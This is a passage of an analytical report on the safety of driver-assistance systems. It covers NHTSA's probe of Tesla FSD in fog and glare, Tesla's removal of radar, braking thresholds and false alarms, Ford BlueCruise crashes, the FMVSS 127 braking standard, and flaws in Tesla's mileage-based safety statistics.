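| 150 metres | 81 mph | 70 mph |

These speeds assume a stationary obstacle and a dry road, but fog often leaves the road damp. At 65 mph in fog with 50 metres of visibility, a car travels 44 metres before the driver brakes, and it hits the obstacle at about 62 mph.

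The car therefore needs to slow down before it detects an obstacle. Slowing from 65 to 40 mph at a gentle 0.2 g takes nearly six seconds and 134 metres. If the software detects fog only once the car is inside it, the car must either brake harder or drive too fast for several seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to reach the brake cannot respond in time to an alert one second before impact.

Tesla has not explained publicly how its detection works, but NHTSA named two versions in its letter, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test each one, and where it had set the threshold. This implies a classifier that scores images and reacts when the score passes the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad views but also raises more false alarms when the view is clear. NHTSA asked Tesla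 for the counts of correct and false alarms, and whether tuning the software to reduce unnecessary braking had led to more missed detections.

The agency also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and hand over control. A system could recognise fog reliably and still fail if these steps together take too long for the driver to avoid a crash.

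### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four FSD crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One was the Rimrock crash. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* says the other three involved Model 3s and that one report alleged an injury. The evaluation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars.

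NHTSA closed its initial investigation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the case covered nine crashes. The closing summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists one death and one injury. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, counts one fatal crash and two with injuries, but NHTSA's table lists only one injured person, so the second "injury incident" is probably the fatal crash.

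The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars from the 2016 to 2026 model years. That is almost 800,000 more than before, mainly because it now includes model years up to 2026. This is the number of cars that have the software, and it doesn't measure how often the software fails.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving (FSD) did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD either did not detect the loss of visibility or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one.

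Tesla had introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The timing suggests that the crash, or reporting it, prompted the work. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. That is a weak claim, because an earlier warning may not prevent a collision. Tesla apparently expected no effect in the other six crashes.

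In the companion document that opened the engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA doubted the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". At the time, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might belong with the nine.

Nine crashes are few for a fleet of this size, but the count is probably incomplete. NHTSA can also find a defect without showing a high crash rate, as it did with Autopilot.

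### Missing labels and late reports

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying and analysing these crashes uniformly. To find crashes in glare, Tesla needs data showing that glare was present, but the software would not have recorded glare it didn't detect. The worst failures of degradation detection may therefore be the hardest to find. NHTSA believes the limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

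Tesla did not report the Rimrock crash until 27 June 2024, seven months after Story died. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, but the public documents do not show when Tesla learned of this one.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25002, into delays in Tesla's reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that October, lists more than 120 Tesla reports that may have been late. One of them, number 13781-7181, is also among the reports behind the visibility investigation.

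In the letter, NHTSA asked about possible causes, including faulty communication modules in the cars and outages in the databases that Tesla searches for crashes. It understood that some data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended, and that Tesla was working through the backlog. It asked Tesla to confirm that this review was complete. If the review was not complete, more crashes in poor visibility could still turn up.

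### Why Tesla dropped radar

In May 2021, Tesla began building cars without forward radar. It later turned off the radar in cars that already had it, and removed the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Elon Musk out of it, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

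Musk's reason was that the cameras had become so good that radar did more harm than good. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be able to do the same.

The first argument has some merit. Tesla's radar could not distinguish a stopped truck from a bridge. When the radar returns a strong echo but the camera image looks empty, the software has to choose which to use, and a wrong choice means either a crash or phantom braking. Removing the radar ended these conflicts, though Tesla drivers later complained of phantom braking without it.

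In principle, though, a second sensor should not make an estimate worse. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car with a typical error of 5 metres and a radar measures it with an error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent and the software weights each reading by its reliability, the estimate relies almost entirely on the radar, and the combined error is 5 × 1/√(5² + 1²), or 0.98 metres. If glare then raises the camera's error to 20 metres, the combined error is still just under 1 metre.

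The calculation assumes that both sensors are measuring the same object and that the software has a good estimate of each sensor's reliability. Musk's argument is strongest when these assumptions fail, such as when the radar's echo comes from a sign above the road. It is much weaker in glare or fog, when the noise comes from the camera.

In private messages that Electrek published, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, pointed him to existing high-definition radars, and Musk did not respond to that point.

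The comparison with human eyes gives Tesla only limited support. Human drivers also crash in glare and fog, and had done so at Rimrock minutes before the Tesla arrived, but a careful driver slows down when they can't see the road. A camera-only car can be safe if it does the same, but it first has to detect that its view is obscured, and NHTSA doubts that Tesla's system can do this.

### What radar and lidar could add

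Radar works well in fog because of its long wavelength. Automotive radar operates at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of nearly 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are typically a few hundredths of a millimetre across or smaller, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Visible light has a wavelength far shorter than the droplets are wide, and the droplets scatter it strongly. Most airborne dust is also much smaller than a radar wavelength, and sun glare does not affect radar.

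Lidar measures distance with pulses of infrared laser light. Because the light's wavelength is only about 1 or 1.5 micrometres, fog scatters the pulses much as it scatters visible light, so Jalopnik overstates lidar's performance in fog when it groups it with radar as little affected by poor visibility. Lidar has a clearer advantage in sun glare, because it supplies its own light in a narrow band and can filter out most of the rest. *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) reports that nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles use radar and lidar together with cameras. Newsday notes that lidar is more expensive and that Musk has dismissed it as unnecessary.

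Restoring Tesla's old radar and software rules might not have saved Johna Story. Because the 4Runner had stopped, it would have looked much like a signpost to an ordinary radar, and a person on foot returns only a weak echo. The old software would also have required the camera, which was facing the sun, to confirm the obstacle before emergency braking. Radar would have helped only if the software had braked on radar evidence alone, or if the radar had been a newer type with much finer resolution.

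Radar is more likely to have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of a lead vehicle. If that vehicle was moving, even an old radar could have followed it through fog or glare. NHTSA has not said how many of the lead vehicles were moving.

A second sensor can also help the software detect when the camera view is degraded. If the radar is tracking a car 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and the software has a reason to slow down before it determines which. A camera-only system can compare overlapping cameras, but fog or low sun may affect all the forward cameras at once. The system then has to judge how degraded the images are from the images themselves.

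Tesla may have better evidence. It gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for the tests, data and messages behind the document, and for comparisons of how the system performed in poor visibility before and after the 2021 switch to cameras only.

Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA is known to have read the document, so Electrek goes too far in saying that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the document's title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. NHTSA's description makes the document worth asking for, but does not establish that Tesla knew its cars were unsafe.

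### The photon-counting claim

Tesla has offered a remedy that does not need radar. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had made a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare.

The phrase probably means that the neural network receives the sensor's raw readings, without the processing that turns them into a picture for people. That processing compresses the range of brightness and can lose faint differences near the sun. The idea is sensible because a network working from the raw readings could detect some of those differences.

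But it cannot eliminate glare in general. A pixel that has reached its limit holds no further information, even in the raw data. Stray light also makes objects harder to distinguish before the sensor counts any photons. Suppose a dark car sends 1,000 photons to one pixel and the road behind it sends 1,200 to another. The random variation in such a count is about its square root, or 35, so the difference of 200 stands out. If scattered sunlight adds 20,000 photons to both, the variation rises to about 146 and the difference barely exceeds it. Averaging over many pixels would recover much of the contrast for a nearby car, but a distant car fills too few pixels for this to help as much.

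The same limit applies in fog, where light from the vehicle never reaches the lens. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, covered only glare.

NHTSA asked Tesla how much the technique reduces or eliminates the problem and which hardware versions can use it. It also asked whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash. Hardware may matter a good deal. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, Tesla says it has changed cameras on older vehicles.

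### A driver who may be blinded too

In the Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, an attentive driver could typically have seen the hazard for eight seconds, and so could have acted as a backup to the system. But low sun and fog can block the car's view and the driver's at the same time. At Rimrock, the police blamed the sun in the driver's eyes, so even a driver who was watching the road might not have seen Story in time.

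An attentive driver could still have slowed down when he lost sight of the road. But the car was controlling its own speed, and a driver who sees it hold that speed may assume the cameras can see further than he can. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

In 2024, Tesla released an update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected safety. Tesla may have wanted to keep frequent alerts from annoying drivers into ignoring them, which would be a reasonable aim. But a driver has to look at the screen to notice a silent message, and has good reason not to when sun glare makes the road hard to see.

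Tesla's public messages may also have undermined the warning. NHTSA quoted fifteen statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implied more capability than the system has. In one post, Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to someone who had shared a video describing FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". Both posts appeared after the Rimrock crash, so they cannot have misled that driver, but they reached people who use the software now.

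When the investigation opened, Michael Brooks, who runs the non-profit Center for Auto Safety, saw it as a change of direction. He told Krisher that NHTSA had previously been "putting the onus on the driver rather than the car" and was now asking whether the system could detect hazards. He was partly right. In 2024 the agency set out to assess whether FSD could "detect and respond appropriately" to poor visibility. By 2026 it had defined the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect that the system was degraded and warn the driver. This places the alleged fault in the car, but the expected remedy still relies on the driver to take over.

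If fog limits the driver's view to 50 metres, a prompt warning at 65 mph comes too late unless the car also slows down. Tesla could fix the defect as defined by making the alert louder and earlier, and still have a car that drives too fast to stop within the distance that it or its driver can see. NHTSA seems aware of this, because it asked Tesla how the car uses its brakes and steering before handing over control.

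### Where the investigation stands

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for these requests to 23 September. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the quieter alert and the marketing statements.

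The case was still open in October 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, mentions no recall or closure. NHTSA must complete this stage before it can seek a recall. Electrek says the stage usually takes 18 months, which would mean finishing in September 2027, though the Autopilot analysis took 22 months.

Reports of similar trouble have continued. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD failed to slow for a passing train at a railway crossing in fog, and that he swerved at the last moment. In a more familiar kind of crash, shortly before midnight on 13 October, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators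 had not confirmed this. The account does not mention glare, fog or dust.

In July NHTSA asked Tesla how far each version of its hardware can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Those distances would show how fast each car can safely drive in each condition, and how much detection range the older cars lost when Tesla switched off their radar. Outsiders may learn little from Tesla's answers. When NHTSA upgraded the case, its investigation page held 55 documents, and Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

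## Missed obstacles and false alarms

Carmakers design the software to brake only when there is strong evidence of an obstacle, and sometimes that evidence comes too late. A car that braked for every possible obstacle would probably have stopped for the fire truck in Culver City, but it would also brake for bridges, signs and shadows, and its owner would soon switch the feature off.

Two rates describe how well such a system works. The hit rate is the share of real obstacles for which the car brakes. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects for which it brakes. The software scores each object on how much it resembles a real obstacle, and the car brakes if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also hits.

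### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that every mile a car's sensors pick up one harmless object that resembles an obstacle, and every 100,000 miles they pick up one real stopped vehicle. The car brakes for 99 per cent of the stopped vehicles and 0.1 per cent of the harmless objects.

Over 100,000 miles, the detector brakes for about 100 harmless objects and one stopped vehicle, so about 99 per cent of its stops are false alarms. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience a false alarm about once a month and encounter a stopped vehicle about once every eight years. The detector rarely misclassifies any one object, but the car passes so many harmless ones that false alarms far outnumber correct stops.

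The share of brakings that are correct is *h*/(*h* + *nf*), where *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *n* is the number of harmless objects the car meets for each real obstacle. For half the brakings to be correct, *nf* must equal *h*. If *n* is 100,000, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of its original value.

The carmaker could do that by raising the threshold, but the car would then miss more real vehicles. The next table assumes that the scores of real vehicles and those of harmless objects follow bell curves of the same width.

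| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False brakings per 100,000 miles | Share of brakings that are correct | Stopped vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 100 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 95.5% | 10 | 9% | 1 in 22 |
| 0.001% | 87.5% | 1 | 47% | 1 in 8 |

Tesla used to require the camera and radar to agree before emergency braking, which worked much like a high threshold. Suppose each sensor detects 95 per cent of real obstacles and 1 per cent of harmless objects, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, it brakes for about 90 per cent of real obstacles and 0.01 per cent of harmless objects. If it brakes when either sensor detects something, those figures rise to 99.75 per cent and about 2 per cent.

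The trade-off described so far assumes fixed equipment, but carmakers can improve it. Better sensors or a better-trained network move the two bell curves further apart, so both errors fall at once. In the example, increasing that distance by a little over a fifth would let the car keep its 99 per cent hit rate with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent. The trade-off therefore doesn't excuse poor sensing. But a company still has to choose a threshold for the equipment it sells, and the car uses that threshold until the next update.

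Some failures have little to do with the threshold. In the Williston crash, the log contained no sign that the system had identified the trailer, so a more cautious setting might not have helped.

### The phantom-braking investigation

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened PE22002, an investigation of phantom braking in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners' complaints had begun to climb the previous November, and the agency had 314 when it opened the investigation. After removing duplicates, it eventually counted about 25,900 incidents in complaints made to the agency and to Tesla.

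Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop or leave their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions.

The braking came from cruise control, used alone or as part of Autopilot or FSD, not from automatic emergency braking. A loss of 15 mph over two seconds is about 0.34 g, which is within the 0.5 g limit the NTSB reported for TACC. If the driver behind held a steady speed for those two seconds, the gap would shrink by about 22 feet. At 65 mph, that is just under a quarter of a one-second following gap.

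The complaints partly coincided with Tesla's removal of radar in mid-2021, which left the system relying on cameras. If cameras alone were worse at distinguishing shadows from obstacles, this change may have increased both missed obstacles and false alarms. The timing is weak evidence, though, because complaints also rose with publicity, including the opening of the investigation.

In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at reducing unexpected braking. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the case on 29 June without any action by Tesla. The agency cited the low hazard to drivers and said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

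NHTSA did not report whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles. Complaints about phantom braking would fall whether the updates improved obstacle recognition or just raised the threshold for braking. Some owners may also have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it.

### Weighing a false braking against a crash

The best threshold for braking depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a false braking does harm *F*, hitting a real obstacle does harm *M*, and the obstacle is real with probability *p*. Braking is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. If hitting a stopped vehicle is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless slowdown, the car should slow once *p* passes about 0.1 per cent. By that standard, the detector in the invented example would be worth using even though 99 per cent of its brakings are mistakes.

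PE22002 suggests that a single needless slowdown does very little harm. It found about 25,900 incidents and no collisions, while NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found 211 frontal collisions, 13 of them fatal. The two investigations covered different cars and years, and neither shows how many crashes a lower braking threshold would have prevented. But together they suggest Tesla could have accepted more false slowing in exchange for earlier slowing for real obstacles.

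False emergency braking is much more dangerous. Suppose a car at 65 mph brakes at 1 g for no reason, and a driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at a closing speed of about 33 mph. According to Land Line, NHTSA is investigating 18 complaints of false emergency braking in Freightliner trucks. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane.

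This is a good reason to set a high threshold for emergency braking, but not for milder responses. A car can stop accelerating on weak evidence of an obstacle, slow gently on somewhat stronger evidence, and brake hard only when it is nearly certain. At Culver City, holding the Tesla's speed for another second or two instead of accelerating would have barely delayed the driver if the lane had been empty. If the software had any early sign of the fire truck, it should have required stronger evidence that the lane was clear before speeding up.

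The formula leaves out how drivers respond to frequent false slowing. Those who get used to overriding it may press the accelerator out of habit when the obstacle is real, or they may switch the system off.

### Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways at up to 80 mph, while a camera checks where they are looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving 2022 Mustang Mach-Es. Ford set the cruise control in these cars not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, even if the sensors had detected them. Ford counted a vehicle as stationary if the sensors had never registered it moving.

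Ford told the board it made this choice to avoid braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports. A faster car has to identify an obstacle from further away, where its sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target. Stopping from 75 mph at 0.5 g takes about 376 feet, and at that distance a 12-foot lane is less than two degrees wide, so a small error in direction can make a roadside sign appear to be in the car's path. Stopping from 30 mph takes only 60 feet, and at that distance the lane is about 11 degrees wide.

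The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Between 65 and 80 mph, hands-free driving worked but cruise control did not react to stopped cars, so only emergency braking or the driver could respond. Ford said it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at highway speed, as in the two crashes. Drivers could even switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

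On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise at about 75 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed, but was using the central screen to find directions to a charging station and looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds before the crash.

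Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius, and the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The driver-monitoring system recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds, apparently because she was holding the phone in her line of sight to the road.

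Neither Ford braked or steered away. In Philadelphia, the combined camera and radar system detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact but did not request emergency braking because the detection confidence was too low. The NTSB thought the detection probably came from the radar, since the camera had not detected a threat. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

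A lower threshold at that moment would have changed little, because braking at 1 g for 0.4 seconds reduces speed by only about 9 mph. The car needed to recognise the Elantra seconds earlier. It may have had weaker evidence by then, but this can't be checked because its log stored details only of the vehicle the software had selected as the lead vehicle. The crash is therefore clearer evidence of poor detection than of a badly set threshold.

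The NTSB attributed the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes mainly to drivers who were distracted and relied too much on BlueCruise. It also cited alcohol as a cause in Philadelphia. It listed the system's failure to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor in San Antonio, which it had not done for Culver City. In Philadelphia, it faulted Ford for letting the system drive far above the speed limit.

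The board asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, restrict speeding and improve driver monitoring, but none of its six new recommendations was to remove the 65 mph cut-off. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a system can do. Lower speeds ease the trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms, because the car can collect more evidence before it has to brake.

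WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office also opened an investigation of BlueCruise, which the agency later escalated, according to a Carscoops headline. It is up to NHTSA to decide whether the cut-off is a defect. Board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, according to Shepardson.

### The federal braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which will make automatic emergency braking compulsory on nearly all new cars and light trucks. The standard sets requirements for both missed obstacles and false alarms. According to the NTSB, the system must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, it must activate, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. These requirements also apply at night with headlights on low beam.

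That is a large increase over earlier tests. When Ford built the two Mach-Es, NHTSA's rating programme tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph.

FMVSS 127 would have required the San Antonio car to brake, but not to stop in time. The NTSB estimated that if the car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. Doecke and colleagues (2020), whom the board cites, put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash at about 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph.

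NHTSA's 2023 proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, contained two tests for false alarms, and 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists both for the final standard. In one, the car approaches a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which reflects radar strongly but is safe to drive over. In the other, the car passes between two vehicles that are outside its path.

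A car could pass both tests and still brake falsely far too often. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car brakes for fewer than one harmless object in 100,000, testers would have to present about 300,000 such objects without a false alarm. Neither test targets shadows, which many Tesla drivers mentioned in their complaints. The standard is much stricter about missed vehicles than about false alarms, so a company could meet it by lowering the threshold for braking, which would cause more phantom braking.

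The standard's tests include crossing pedestrians but not crossing vehicles. Its text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines a lead vehicle as a test device "facing the same direction" and ahead in the same lane. A car could therefore comply and still drive into a crossing trailer like those at Williston, Delray Beach and Warrenton. That definition also excludes a fire truck parked at an angle across the lane.

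Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small-volume manufacturers have another year. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year, but carmakers sued to overturn it and called the 62 mph requirement unrealistic, as Carrier Management reported in January 2025. NHTSA had already rejected most of the changes that carmakers and others had requested, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In April 2026, the lawsuit was on hold while the Department of Transportation prepared a proposal for more time, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

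That proposal, which NHTSA published on 24 November 2026, would move the main deadline to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which emergency braking had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Ford had named the same conditions to the NTSB. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the risks it creates.

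The extension is only a proposal, despite the press release's title, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts it. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling it "an unnecessary delay". The preliminary tests support NHTSA's view that many current cars would fail. They are weaker grounds for moving the deadline, since carmakers still have nearly three years to improve the systems and a later date gives them less reason to hurry.

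## What highway miles could and could not show

By the time of the Williston crash, Tesla's customers had driven about 130 million miles with Autopilot on. Tesla has used fleet mileage ever since as its main public evidence that its driver assistance is safe. Nearly all of those miles are in ordinary traffic, and they show that a driver and the system together can handle it. They provide much less evidence about how the system handles a trailer across the road, because a car rarely meets one, and when it does, an attentive driver usually brakes before the system's failure can cause a crash.

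### What is known about Tesla's testing

Very little is public about how Tesla tested Autopilot before releasing it in October 2015. The report that closed NHTSA's Williston inquiry describes Tesla's work on driver misuse but contains no results from Tesla's tests of braking for crossing or stopped vehicles. In its later investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla and other manufacturers how they validated their systems, but its 2024 summary does not describe their answers. Tesla may have tested Autopilot with a crossing trailer before 2016 and accepted the result, or it may never have run such a test.

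More is known about FSD, because Tesla had to persuade European regulators to approve it. *Article 39*, Tesla's collection of studies supporting its application, reports that the company's engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD's performance. Tesla also ran over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, counting each encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk as one test. FSD passed more than 99 per cent of them, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events.

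The mileage is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a car crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is 3. Driving 793,000 miles without a crash therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates worse than one crash per 265,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average American vehicle has one major collision per 660,000 miles. At that rate, a car would have a 30 per cent chance of driving 793,000 miles without one. The fixed-route tests are better evidence for the road features they covered, but Tesla's examples of those features do not include a truck across the road or a fire engine in the lane.

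Tesla also looks for failures in video from customers' cars. Carrier Management's article on a May 2026 Reuters investigation mentions a "trauma team" that reviewed near misses. Former employees who labelled the videos described cars that hit a concrete wall, failed to avoid a construction zone or nearly struck children, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office. Seven of them told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Their job was to look at failures, so their impressions are poor evidence of how often FSD fails, but their accounts show that Tesla had a way to find rare failures without waiting for crashes. Tesla has not published the requirements a new version must meet before release.

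### One death in 130 million miles

After the Williston crash, Tesla said its data showed "a statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving when drivers supervised Autopilot. It cited one death in 130 million miles, which cannot support that claim. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or about 1.4 per 130 million miles. The chance of one death or none over that distance would have been 59 per cent if Autopilot had been as dangerous as average driving, and 23 per cent if it had been twice as dangerous.

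A 95 per cent confidence interval for Autopilot's true death rate at the time runs from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. Tesla may have based its claim on less serious crashes, which are common enough to compare, but it gave no figures for them in its post.

The comparison with the national rate also favored Autopilot, because that rate includes old cars, every kind of road, and motorcycles, which have about 23 rider deaths per 100 million miles.

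### The 40 per cent fall

In January 2017, NHTSA reported that the rate of Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40 per cent after the cars received Autosteer. This looked like much stronger evidence, but NHTSA explained in a footnote that the rates covered all miles before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

NHTSA did not publish the numbers behind the claim. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics company in Maryland, asked for them and then sued. NHTSA argued that releasing them would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", but the government handed over the data in November 2018. The company published the following results in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

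| Cars | Airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,781, by NHTSA's method | 1.33 | 0.81 | Down 39% |
| The 5,714 with complete mileage | 0.76 | 1.21 | Up 59% |

The difference comes largely from missing mileage. For 8,881 cars, Tesla supplied one odometer reading from some time before Autosteer was installed and another from some time after. NHTSA counted the airbag crashes between the two readings but not the miles. Suppose a car drove 5,000 miles before it received Autosteer, but its last reading before the installation was at 1,000. A crash in those 5,000 miles would count against only 1,000, making the "before" rate five times too high. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., the missing miles were concentrated in cars with the least recorded driving before Autosteer. Adding 41 million miles to NHTSA's "before" total would have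 eliminated the fall in the crash rate.

The 59 per cent increase is not reliable either, because it comes from only 13 per cent of the cars, and they were not a random sample. The company's statistical model also produced the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed, which suggests a problem with the data or the sample. The re-analysis discredits NHTSA's figure but does not show that Autosteer made driving more dangerous.

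NHTSA said it was reviewing the re-analysis "with interest" and would comment as appropriate, according to Autocar Pro's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*. Insurance records suggest a smaller effect. The Highway Loss Data Institute, whose findings the re-analysis cites, found 13 per cent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

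### Tesla's current figures

Tesla now publishes separate figures for Autopilot and FSD. The table gives the average distance between crashes for Autopilot, as reported in Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025), and for FSD on highways, as reported in Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

| Tesla's report | With the system on | Teslas driven without it | US average |
|---|---|---|---|
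| Autopilot, third quarter of 2025 | 6.36 million miles | 993,000 miles | 702,000 miles |
| FSD on highways, November 2025 | 8.9 million miles | 5 million miles | 1.5 million miles |

Comparing Autopilot with its own past might avoid some of the problems of comparing it with other driving. InsideEVs noted that the distance between Autopilot crashes had fallen for a third consecutive quarter, though drivers may also have changed which roads they used it on. Electrek (2025) adds that Tesla stopped publishing the figures for over a year and changed earlier ones when it resumed.

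Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Tesla estimates that US drivers average one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. Teslas driven manually with modern safety features cover about 46 per cent of their miles on highways. At the average rates, that mix of roads would produce one major collision every 727,000 miles. A driver with the same collision rates who stayed on highways would go about twice as far between collisions without being any safer on either type of road. The difference in roads accounts for much, but not all, of Autopilot's advantage in the table.

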